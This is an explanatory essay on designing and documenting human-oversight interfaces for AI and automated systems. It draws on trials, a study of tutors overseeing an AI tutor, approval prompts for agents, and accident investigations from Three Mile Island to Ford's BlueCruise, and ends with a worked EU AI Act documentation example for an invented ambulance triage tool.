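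The alert was conspicuous and appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, but it didn't interrupt other work and could be ignored. The tool gave no explanation for its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*. An alert that quoted the caller's words, such as a description of abnormal breathing, would have given the dispatcher something to check. The trial didn't compare alert designs, so it can't show whether this would have worked. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained dispatchers more and that the model needed to produce fewer false alarms.

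The trial also doesn't measure two kinds of reliance. It randomised only calls that triggered the model, so it can't show whether dispatchers became less alert when the model gave no alert. The main analysis excluded false alerts, so it can't show whether displaying them led dispatchers to see arrests that weren't there. A provider could cite the trial as evidence about the benefit of true alerts, but not as a full measure of safe use.

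### Three months of overseeing an AI tutor

Logs and trials reveal little about what it is like to check an AI's work week after week. Faas and colleagues examined this in two stages. In the 2025 co-design workshops, where participants checked an AI's grades, Faas and colleagues identified four things that people wanted from an oversight interface:

- a clear understanding of their role and tasks;
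- insight into what the AI can do and how it reaches its decisions;
- a meaningful contribution to the work;
- contact with other overseers and with the AI.

They combined these with SMART, a model from work psychology, to produce twelve design considerations. In SMART, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands.

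*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attempt to apply these ideas in a real job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week, alongside teaching and marking. The researchers observed twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after 6 and 12 weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

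By the first workshop, tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. One tutor described giving feedback on the assistant's mistakes as "empowering", but others called the task boring or tedious. In week 9 the researchers introduced five new interface features and a revised version of the assistant, which was meant to show tutors the effect of their work.

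| Change | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors choose conversations by criteria such as length | Tutors valued the control and found the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation and a comment for colleagues | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Tutors found it useful but wanted comments more often |
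| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Tutors discussed it little; one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a problem | Some felt more effective, but students couldn't reply |
| Revised assistant | Used tutors' earlier feedback to change the assistant's instructions | Tutors could see an effect, but only once |

The clearest improvements were in variety and contact with colleagues. Between the workshops, ratings for mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and did not change for the eighth. But all but one tutor rated the task as no more connected to other people after the changes than before, even though they praised peer sharing in discussion. Faas and colleagues suggest that peer sharing made tutors more aware of how little contact the task offered. Ratings of how tolerable the work was fell somewhat, perhaps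 because the end of term was busy.

Tutors continued to doubt their impact. The team used their feedback to revise the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before exposing students to the results. A message in the interface thanking tutors for improving the assistant would have been misleading unless someone was regularly acting on their feedback.

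The interface also could not settle what the assistant was supposed to do. Tutors disagreed about how much help it should give, and one noticed that they had judged the same behaviour as a problem in one conversation and "as the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues argue that the missing standard was a decision rather than a piece of information. An interface can display a standard and show where tutors disagree, but the teaching team, the deployer or the provider has to choose the standard. Without one, nobody can calculate how many errors the tutors caught.

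The study measured how eight people experienced their work. It had no comparison group and covered only about three weeks of the new interface. It therefore supports the claim that an interface can make oversight less tedious, but doesn't show that less tedious oversight catches more errors.

The filter, the most popular feature, could even hide some mistakes. If tutors use it to find the conversations that interest them most, they may miss a mistake that recurs in short, dull ones. A deployer could keep the filter so that tutors still have some choice, but also assign each tutor a few conversations at random, which would give an estimate of how often the assistant goes wrong.

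Another risk, according to Faas and colleagues, is that overseers who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own standards. Several tutors enjoyed picking up ideas from the assistant's answers, which made the task more worthwhile. Tutors could reduce the risk by agreeing on what a good answer looks like before they read the assistant's.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

The tutors reviewed conversations after they happened. An AI agent, which can act on a computer by running commands or sending emails, may instead ask its user to approve an action before taking it. Such a prompt is what Baum and Laux call a gate. Faas and colleagues argue that a gate provides no oversight if people approve actions as a matter of routine.

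An approval rate is a poor test of whether users approve requests without reading them, for the same reason that a low override rate is ambiguous. Suppose an agent asks for permission 500 times in a week, and 5 of the requests would cause harm. A user who catches all five approves 99% of requests, only one percentage point less than a user who approves everything unread. A provider could find out whether users notice harmful requests by planting some in a test environment.

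The cost-benefit account of checking suggests that agents should ask for approval less often. If 5 of 500 requests are harmful and a ten-second check reveals half of the harmful ones, checking is worth the user's time only if a harmful action would lose the user at least 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If the agent instead asks only about actions that are hard to undo, and this leaves 40 requests including all 5 harmful ones, the threshold falls to 160 seconds. However, the rule for choosing requests must not leave out the harmful ones, because the user will never see a prompt for those.

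The tutors had other ideas for reducing repetition, such as grouping similar conversations and giving feedback once for each group. Faas and colleagues add that a system could summarise each group, but reviewers would then depend on the summary being accurate. A user whose agent asked for approval of "12 file changes" would also depend on the summary, which would need to show if one of the changes deletes a folder.

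People can check more actions with fewer interruptions if they review them afterwards, and Faas and colleagues expect this kind of review to become more common as AI systems act more independently. It suits actions that someone can reverse, such as an edit to a draft, but not those they can't, such as an email sent to a customer. An interface description for an agent should therefore list which actions wait for approval, which go ahead without it, and which of those the user can undo.

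## Accident investigations

Serious harm is rare, so logs and trials seldom capture it. When an interface plays a part in a death, investigators may spend a year or more working out what the person saw, what was actually happening and what the manuals said. Three of the best-documented cases did not involve AI: the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Therac-25 radiation machine and the Boeing 737 MAX. They are still relevant because in each case people had to judge from a display what an automatic system was doing. Two other investigations, into a self-driving test car and a hands-free driving system, involved software that interprets camera and sensor data, as many AI products do.

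### A light that showed a command

In March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as intended, and then failed to close. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was open, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island.

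Emergency cooling came on automatically. But the operators had learned to keep the water in one part of the system at a specified level, and they feared that the whole system was filling up. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the reactor core uncovered. The commission concluded that if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

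The plant's documents did not correct the mistake. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve did not mention that coolant would keep escaping unless someone closed a second valve to block the leak.

The plant had installed the light as an improvement after the relief valve stuck open a year earlier, as the President's Commission also found. Without it, the operators might have looked harder at their other instruments. The commission blamed a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, including poor training, and did not single out the light. But it did suggest showing operators the actual position of valves.

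### Error codes that operators learned to pass over

More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The firm that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays, had a different problem: its messages were short and almost meaningless. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, several of whom died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner pieced the events together in a 1993 analysis, using court documents and correspondence between the manufacturer and regulators.

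In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The screen showed the corrected entry, but a software fault that appeared only when someone edited quickly caused the machine to produce a beam at X-ray strength without the parts that would have spread and weakened it. The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a reading that suggested the patient had received too little radiation.

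The operator's manual did not explain the code. A sheet attached to the machine described it only as a "dose input 2" error, which the manufacturer later said could mean that the dose was too high or too low. Pressing one key resumed the treatment, and operators were used to pressing it because the machine often stopped for minor reasons. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose and died five months later.

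The manufacturer's engineers could not reproduce the fault, so the hospital put the machine back into use. Three weeks after the first accident, the same error code appeared and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out that the speed of typing triggered the fault.

Leveson and Turner warned against blaming a single bug. The manufacturer had left out hardware safeguards used in an earlier model and relied on software instead. Staff had also heard that an overdose was virtually impossible, which gave them a reason to treat an unexplained code as a nuisance. A clearer message might have spared the first Tyler patient a second dose, but in both Tyler accidents the machine had already given an overdose before the code appeared.

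### A function missing from the manual

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

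The pilots saw airspeed and altitude readings that disagreed, felt the control column shake to warn of a stall, and found the aircraft pitching down, but they saw no message stating that MCAS was active. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the agreement of the US aviation regulator, so before the first crash most pilots did not know it existed.

Boeing had also intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the warning worked only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display, and most had not. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but planned to fix it in a later update. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing warning and the missing guidance among nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. The warning might have helped the crew or mechanics find the bad sensor sooner, but it would not have explained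 why the nose kept dropping.

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted nose-down movement within about four seconds. According to a 2020 US House committee report, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. US investigators also found that Boeing's tests of pilots' responses had not included the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. To avoid this kind of gap in testing, the FDA advises testing medical devices with several simultaneous alarms if users will face them.

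### An alert 0.2 seconds before impact

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night. An automated driving system controlled the car, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

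| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions at each change | None |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | None |
| 0.2 | Planned a gradual slowdown | A sound |
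| 0.02 | Gave up control as the operator turned the wheel | None |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the system time to recheck the hazard, or the operator time to take over. The operator was therefore the main safeguard, but had no signal that the delay had begun. When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from the woman.

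The tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement. Uber's procedures required operators to watch the road, with their hands over the wheel and one foot over the brake. But the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The operator told investigators that they had been focused on the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this.

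The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by the phone. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment and supervision of operators, and for a lack of measures against their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly because the tablet made it easier to record events. The NTSB found that this change had increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard.

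An earlier alert might not have prevented the crash. About 19 minutes before it, the system had warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted its own collision warning, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. A more urgent sound might have produced a faster response, but the operator would still have had little time to avoid the collision.

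Volvo's automatic braking avoided the woman in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that in that last second the system needed to act itself rather than tell a person to act.

### A driver monitor that a glance could reset

Many cars now include a camera to check that the driver is watching the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 involving cars with such a camera. In San Antonio and Philadelphia, Ford cars using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people in total.

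BlueCruise alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. A driver who glanced up just before each alert was due could therefore look away about 96% of the time without triggering one.

The San Antonio driver received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, the driver looked back and forth between the navigation screen and the road.

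| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Navigation screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Navigation screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Navigation screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The system classified the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, but the NTSB estimated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the 30 seconds before the crash. Euro NCAP, a European car-safety rating programme, expects the monitors in top-rated cars to detect a total of 10 seconds of looking away within 30, and to reset only after a two-second look at the road. By that standard, the system should have detected the driver's distraction.

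In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds before the crash. The driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put a person in the same position in a similar car and found that the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver was also drunk and going about 27 mph over the speed limit, so a better monitor might not have prevented this crash.

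Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control did not slow down for vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because false detections are more likely at high speeds and could cause sudden braking. The owner's manual included general warnings, such as to always watch the road, but did not mention the limit. A driver who had felt the car slow for a stopped vehicle at 60 mph could easily expect the same at 70.

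The NTSB did not name this omission as a cause of either crash, and concluded that both drivers were familiar with the system. Not naming it as a cause seems fair for the San Antonio crash, where the driver reported not seeing the stopped car. But drivers decide when to look away partly based on what they think the car will handle, so the omission could matter on other trips.

The NTSB recommended that Ford's driver-monitoring systems add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It did not recommend better warnings in the manual. In its view, warnings against inattention have limited effect, and it is better to design systems that keep drivers engaged.

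### Faults that recur

The five investigations cover very different machines, but some of the same faults appear in more than one.

| Fault | Where it appeared | A possible version in the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows a command or an entry, not the actual state | The valve light; the corrected entry on the Therac-25 | "Changed to urgent" appears before the patient has moved up the queue |
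| An alert does not explain what is wrong | "Malfunction 54"; the alarms at Three Mile Island | The same sound means a worsening patient or a loose cable |
| The system's behaviour changes without the user knowing | MCAS; BlueCruise's cruise control above 65 mph | Labels wait for confirmation by day but not at night |
| The person has too little time to act | The alert in Tempe; MCAS | The 60 seconds run out while the nurse is with another patient |

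A screenshot would not show any of the examples in the last column. To find them, a reader would need to know what triggers each message, when the system changes its behaviour, and how much time the nurse has after the first noticeable sign.

The valve light gave people false information about the machine. Ford's monitor in San Antonio had a related fault, giving the machine false information about a person. A hospital could make the same mistake if it treated a click on "confirm" as proof that the nurse had read the label.

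### How often the same interface worked

Accident reports start from a failure, so they show little about how often people used the same interface safely. The Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same street 23.5 minutes before the crash, without an accident. If the woman had crossed the road a minute later, nobody would have investigated, although the interface and the operator's behaviour would have been just as dangerous.

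Near misses can fill some of the gap. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another nuclear plant with a reactor by the same manufacturer, and operators there also wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power, and someone closed the blocking valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious harm. The Lion Air aircraft had the same MCAS problem on the flight before the one that crashed. That crew, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. In both pairs of events, similar faults had very different results for reasons that had little to do with the display.

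The Tempe investigation is unusual because it includes a figure for normal use. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. One death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 9,000 to 1 in 2 million (a 95% confidence interval). Even this range is probably misleading, because the route was one of five that Uber tested on in the area, and the NTSB reported its figure only after a death occurred on it.

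The reports also cover only the accidents that investigators hear about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of such crashes is probably incomplete. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on. A lack of reported accidents is therefore weak evidence that an interface is safe.

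A fatal crash does not show that a system is worse than its competitors. Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, two US organisations that rate driving systems, had rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably against other manufacturers' systems. The NTSB also considered its gaze camera an improvement on systems that only check for a hand on the wheel.

### Hindsight and causes

Investigators know how an accident turned out, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The importance of the valve light at Three Mile Island is easier to see now than it was for the operators, who had to pick out the useful signs from more than 100 alarms. A mistake that looks careless in a report may have been reasonable given what the person could see.

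This objection applies less to warnings written before an accident. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote that the Davis-Besse incident could well have damaged the core if the plant had been at full power. The Boeing test pilot's slow reaction also came years before the crashes. But investigators look for warnings about the accident that happened, and companies may hold many similar memos about accidents that never happened. A warning can therefore show that someone foresaw a danger without showing that it stood out at the time.

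Investigators also struggle to separate an interface's effect from other causes. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, Ethiopian, US and French investigators had the same flight recordings but disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, installed a camera to monitor attention, ended the braking delay and cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. With so many changes, a better safety record afterwards would not show which one was responsible.

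Accident reports provide details about real danger that experiments cannot ethically create. The people involved had far more at stake than participants in many online studies, who stand to earn only a few cents, and some had months of experience with the system. Recorded data can also correct people's accounts of their own attention. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", but the car's data showed otherwise.

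A provider can combine the two kinds of evidence by recreating an accident in a test. For example, it could show 40 nurses a screen that says "Changed to urgent" although the patient has not moved in the queue, and show another 40 a screen with the patient's actual place. Counting how many nurses in each group notice the problem would provide the comparison that an accident report lacks.

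## Writing the description: a worked example

Investigators can study recordings and interview witnesses after an accident, but an authority trying to prevent one may have little more than the provider's file. *PASTA* (2026), a paper on checking AI systems against several policies, reports that most regulatory audits of AI systems depend on documentation as their main evidence. If the provider's file omits a hazard in the user interface, the authority may never learn of it.

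The example below is a tool for an ambulance service. The tool and all the details and figures in its descriptions are invented. It processes the audio of emergency calls and recommends a priority for each one. The operators are call-takers, who talk to the caller and decide the priority. Dispatchers then send ambulances in order of priority. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatch, so a real tool of this kind would be high-risk.

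### Two sentences that might pass as "basic"

> The screen shows a recommended priority from 1 to 4 for each emergency call, with the main reasons for it. The call-taker can accept or change the recommendation, and a supervisor can switch the tool off.

These two sentences would be true of two very different tools, although a provider could argue that they satisfy point 1(g) of Annex IV.

| Situation | First tool | Second tool |
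|---|---|---|
| The call-taker does nothing | The call waits for a decision | The recommendation takes effect after 30 seconds |
| The sound on the line fails | "No recommendation" appears | The last number stays on the screen |
| The call-taker changes a priority after an ambulance has left | The dispatcher gets an alert | Only the number changes |
| The supervisor switches the tool off | The queue stays on the screen | The queue disappears |

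Suppose the service takes 600 calls a day, the tool sets too low a priority for 12 of them (2%), and for one call in ten, call-takers are too busy to respond within 30 seconds. With the second tool, about one of the 12 wrong recommendations would take effect each day before anyone had checked it. With the first, the call would wait for a decision, which could also be dangerous, but nobody would mistake it for a call that someone had assessed.

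### A fuller version

The fuller version describes one specific design. The last column gives a reason for including each field and would not be part of the description. The first four fields cover who uses the tool and what they see.

| Field | Description | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Users and roles | Call-takers confirm or change priorities. Dispatchers see the priorities and send ambulances. Shift supervisors can also change settings and switch the tool off. | Article 26 requires deployers to give the people who oversee a system the necessary authority |
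| Screens | The call screen is for choosing a priority and shows the transcript, the recommendation and the reasons for it. The queue screen is for sending ambulances and lists open calls in their actual order. The supervisor screen is for changing settings and has the off switch. | The valve light at Three Mile Island showed a command, not the valve's actual position |
| Output | A number from 1 (send an ambulance now) to 4 (a nurse will call back within two hours), with up to three quotations from the caller as reasons. It appears 40 to 60 seconds into the call, even if the call-taker has not yet chosen a priority. | Veterinary radiologists reported more of the AI's findings when they saw its output first |
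| Uncertainty and missing data | "Low confidence" appears beside the number when the tool's estimated chance of being right is below 70%. In tests, 58% of these recommendations were right, compared with 93% of the others. If the tool cannot hear or understand the caller, the screen shows "No recommendation", never an earlier number. | Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" |

The entry on output specifies quotations because the form of an explanation may affect reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong recommendations, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret. A reader would therefore need to know if the call tool displayed three similar past calls instead of quotations.

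The provider could also add the kinds of call for which the tool is least accurate. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) found that information about an AI's strengths and weaknesses helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than confidence levels alone did. For example, the call screen might show that the tool is right in 74% of calls from people who are not with the patient and 90% of other calls.

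The next seven fields cover what the call-taker can do, how long they have to do it, and what record remains.

| Field | Description | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected choices | The call screen preselects the recommended priority. Priorities 1 and 2 take effect after 30 seconds unless the call-taker changes them. Priorities 3 and 4 take effect only when the call-taker confirms them. | An approval step and a time-limited veto can look the same in a screenshot |
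| Alerts and time to respond | A tone sounds once when a recommendation rises to 1. If the call-taker has not chosen a priority, the 1 takes effect 30 seconds later. In tests, 3 in 10 tones were for callers who needed priority 1. | In the Copenhagen trial, frequent false alarms gave dispatchers reason to doubt the alerts |
| Disregard | The call-taker can choose a priority before the recommendation appears, and the tool will not replace it. | Article 14(4)(d) requires that people can disregard an output |
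| Override | Pressing a number from 1 to 4 replaces the recommendation at once, without asking for a reason. | Having to give a reason might discourage people from overriding |
| Reverse | "Change" moves a call in the queue after its priority has taken effect. It does not send or recall an ambulance, so the call-taker must also tell the dispatcher. | Article 14(4)(d) lists reversing an output separately from overriding it |
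| Stop | "Manual" removes all recommendations within five seconds. Calls keep any priority already in effect, and the rest move to the top of the queue. | Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to stop in a safe state |
| Log | Each recommendation and the time it appeared, the call-taker's choice, and whether the priority took effect by confirmation or by timer. The log does not show whether anyone read the reasons. | A log of final ratings alone could not show whether VioGén or the police had made an error |

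The timer applies only to high priorities because the two kinds of error have different consequences. If a busy call-taker ignores a wrong priority 1, the service sends an unneeded ambulance, whereas ignoring a wrong priority 4 could leave a patient waiting two hours for a nurse to call.

The entry on reversing a priority discloses a weakness, because a call-taker who changes a 4 to a 1 might reasonably but wrongly assume that an ambulance will now set off. A provider that has to document this weakness may decide to fix it instead. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. One theory it reports is that developers who must justify their choices in writing make them more carefully.

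The last three fields cover what differs between customers and between versions.

| Field | Description | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and accessibility | The screens are in French and Dutch. The tool can analyse calls only in French, and shows "No recommendation" for other languages. Every colour has a matching number, and every tone a flashing border. | AESIA's checklist covers both, and a bilingual screen could hide the limits of the model |
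| Settings the deployer can change | Supervisors can set the timer to between 15 and 60 seconds, or turn it off so that every priority waits for confirmation. The current setting appears on every call screen. Nobody at the ambulance service can remove the confirmation step for priorities 3 and 4. | The FDA's draft guidance recommends listing settings and how users can tell which one is active |
| Interface version and tests | Interface 3.2, model 7. In tests, 40 call-takers each handled 50 simulated calls, 10 of them with a wrong recommendation. They accepted 1,440 of 1,600 right recommendations and 140 of 400 wrong ones. Of those 140, 90 gave too low a priority. | These counts let a reader tell good judgement from general reluctance |

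A reader can work out from the last entry that call-takers accepted 90% of right recommendations and 35% of wrong ones, so discrimination was 55 percentage points. The provider would keep the full test report under point 2(g) of Annex IV and refer to it here. It could also attach a screenshot of each screen and a short recording of the timer running out.

### When another company builds the screen

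Some providers sell only a programming interface. In that case, the ambulance service's own software sends in the audio of a call and gets back a priority, and the service builds the screen itself. Annex IV requires only information that applies to the system, so the provider could truthfully write that it supplies no user interface.

It can still describe what each value means, which code stands for missing data, how long an answer takes, and which warnings the service's screen must display. The warnings can count as oversight measures for the deployer to carry out under Article 14(3).

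For systems sold as an online service, AESIA recommends that the technical documentation also state any limits on use, such as a maximum number of requests a day. Such a limit affects safety when the system handles emergency calls. If the emergency service reached it during a major accident, the screen might go blank or keep displaying the previous caller's priority. The provider can describe the error message its system sends, but only the emergency service can describe what the call-taker sees when that happens.

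The law does not clearly require anyone to write that second part. If the service built the whole tool on a general-purpose language model and put it into use under its own name, it would be the provider and would have to prepare the full technical documentation. If it only adds a screen to a finished high-risk system, it is probably still a deployer and does not have to prepare that documentation. This would change if the screen counted as a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The original provider can partly make up for the missing description by including a sample screen and minimum display rules in the instructions for use, which the deployer must follow.

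In other cases, a software company builds the recommendations into its own dispatch program and sells that program to ambulance services. Under Article 25, a company that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market generally becomes its provider. Companies that supply parts of such a system must agree in writing with the provider on what information and help they will give. The dispatch company should therefore write the interface description, using the supplier's account of what the outputs mean and how they can fail.

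Both companies can describe their own parts accurately and still miss a fault in how the parts work together. For example, the dispatch program might have no space for the words "Low confidence" and leave them out. *AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a summary sheet that lists each component of a system with its version and a link to its documentation. The link would lead to a correct description of the warning, but the reader would not learn from it that call-takers never see the warning. To find that out, the dispatch company has to send a low-confidence result through its own program and record what appears on the screen.

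Winecoff and Bogen note that staff at an organisation that relies on another's model often can't ask the original developers about anything missing or confusing in the documentation. A contract would help if it named the company responsible for each field and a person who answers questions about it.

### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot version of the call tool might answer call-takers' questions in free text, so the provider could not list every possible output. The provider could still describe what stays the same, such as where answers appear, how to stop an answer, whether answers come with sources, and what happens when the chatbot has no answer.

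The provider can also measure how much the answers vary. It could submit each of 200 test calls ten times and report how many received the same priority every time. However, if the chatbot gives a particular call the wrong priority 5% of the time, the error has only about a 40% chance of appearing in ten attempts.

The deployer may also have written standing instructions for the chatbot. An instruction to keep answers under 30 words, for example, could cut off a warning. The provider might not know about these instructions, so the deployer has to record them itself.

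Sample answers give an authority only a limited idea of such a system, so the provider could add a test account. Winecoff and Bogen report evidence that interactive documentation can significantly improve understanding, especially among non-technical readers. However, it can overwhelm them if the provider organises it badly, and it takes more work to maintain.

An AI agent could send the ambulance itself. The provider can describe which actions the agent can take and how it asks for approval, and the deployer can describe the permissions it has granted the agent. A description for the ambulance service might include this table.

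| Action | Before the agent acts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Send an ambulance | No approval needed | The dispatcher can recall it |
| Text advice to the caller | The call-taker approves the wording | Nobody can withdraw it |
| Close a call | The call-taker approves | The call-taker can reopen it for an hour |

A description of the model alone would not contain this information. *Policy Cards* (2025) points out that agents built on the same model can behave differently under different operating constraints. It proposes a machine-readable file that sets out the rules a deployed agent must follow and the evidence that must accompany its decisions. Software could generate part of the table above from such a file, which would help keep it current.

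### An update that changes a default

Suppose version 3.3 of the interface lets priorities 3 and 4 take effect after 30 seconds as well. The model is still version 7, so a file and a log that identify only the model would not show which rule applied on a given night.

AESIA suggests a table that links each version of the system to the versions of its components. Listing the interface as a component with its own version number would solve this problem. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, recommends treating each version of a document as a permanent record of the system at one point in time. The provider would then add a new description for version 3.3 and keep the one for 3.2.

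Golpayegani and colleagues ask which changes should lead a provider to update its documentation. They consider substantial modifications an obvious but incomplete answer, partly because it is unclear which changes count as substantial. The provider doesn't have to settle that question before updating the interface description, because Article 11 requires it to keep the technical documentation up to date whether or not a change is large enough to require a new assessment.

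The entry for this update could be short:

> Interface 3.3 replaces 3.2 and uses the same model. Priorities 3 and 4 now take effect after 30 seconds unless the call-taker changes them. Previously, the call-taker had to confirm them. No call-takers have tested this version with wrong recommendations.

If the provider has to write the last sentence, it might decide to run the test before releasing the update. The ambulance service can add when it installed the new version, what it told its call-takers and which settings it chose. If a supervisor later lengthens the timer, the service may be the only party that knows about the change.

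Providers can also plan for such changes. *AI Cards* has a section for changes that the provider decides on in advance and their expected effects on performance and risk. A provider that expects to offer several timer settings could test and describe all of them before the first sale.

### How much detail is enough

The Act asks only for a "basic" description, and there are good reasons to keep it short. Each extra line takes time to write and can go out of date, and other parts of the technical documentation already cover oversight and testing. The Act's overall burden is also disputed. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time.

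People may also read less than the writer expects. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every AI explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would. Of the 15 people whom Lucaj and colleagues interviewed about their templates, seven worried that covering every task would overwhelm someone responsible for only one.

The strongest evidence for brevity comes from *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 235 people to write emails for or against two invented AI systems, a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a number-plate reader for a car park. Each person used a short card for one system and a longer report for the other. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

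| Readers | Rating with report | Rating with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| General public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

All three groups wrote better emails in less time with the card. This supports starting with a good summary, but it is weaker evidence for leaving details out, because the card also had a clearer layout and the experiment can't separate the effect of layout from that of length. The raters gave high marks for specific and varied arguments about topics such as risks and benefits, which the card set out under headings. They did not test whether readers could find a hazard. Some participants thought the card too thin, and Bogucka and colleagues do not see cards as replacing detailed reports, particularly where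 someone needs evidence of compliance.

The argument that the details are elsewhere in the file holds only if someone has put them there. Existing templates make it easy to leave out the interface. *AI Cards* has nine sections but none for the interface, probably because it cites the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which did not require an interface description. One section records whether people can correct an output or reverse it later, but has no entry for a timer.

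*TechOps* has separate templates for datasets, models and applications. Its chart of the Act's requirements assigns the interface description only to the dataset template, although the operator's screen is part of the application. The application template has a section on human oversight, with space for override options, user training and the system's limitations, but the paper does not mention defaults there.

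Documents in actual use have gaps too. Winecoff and Bogen report that developers under time pressure sometimes reuse text written for a different system. They also cite a finding that fewer than 30% of public model cards include evaluation results. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) suggests this may be partly because developers see the cards merely as marketing. A provider can leave a tool's failures out of a general description. Specific fields would make this harder, because skipping a question such as "What appears when data is missing?" would leave a visible blank.

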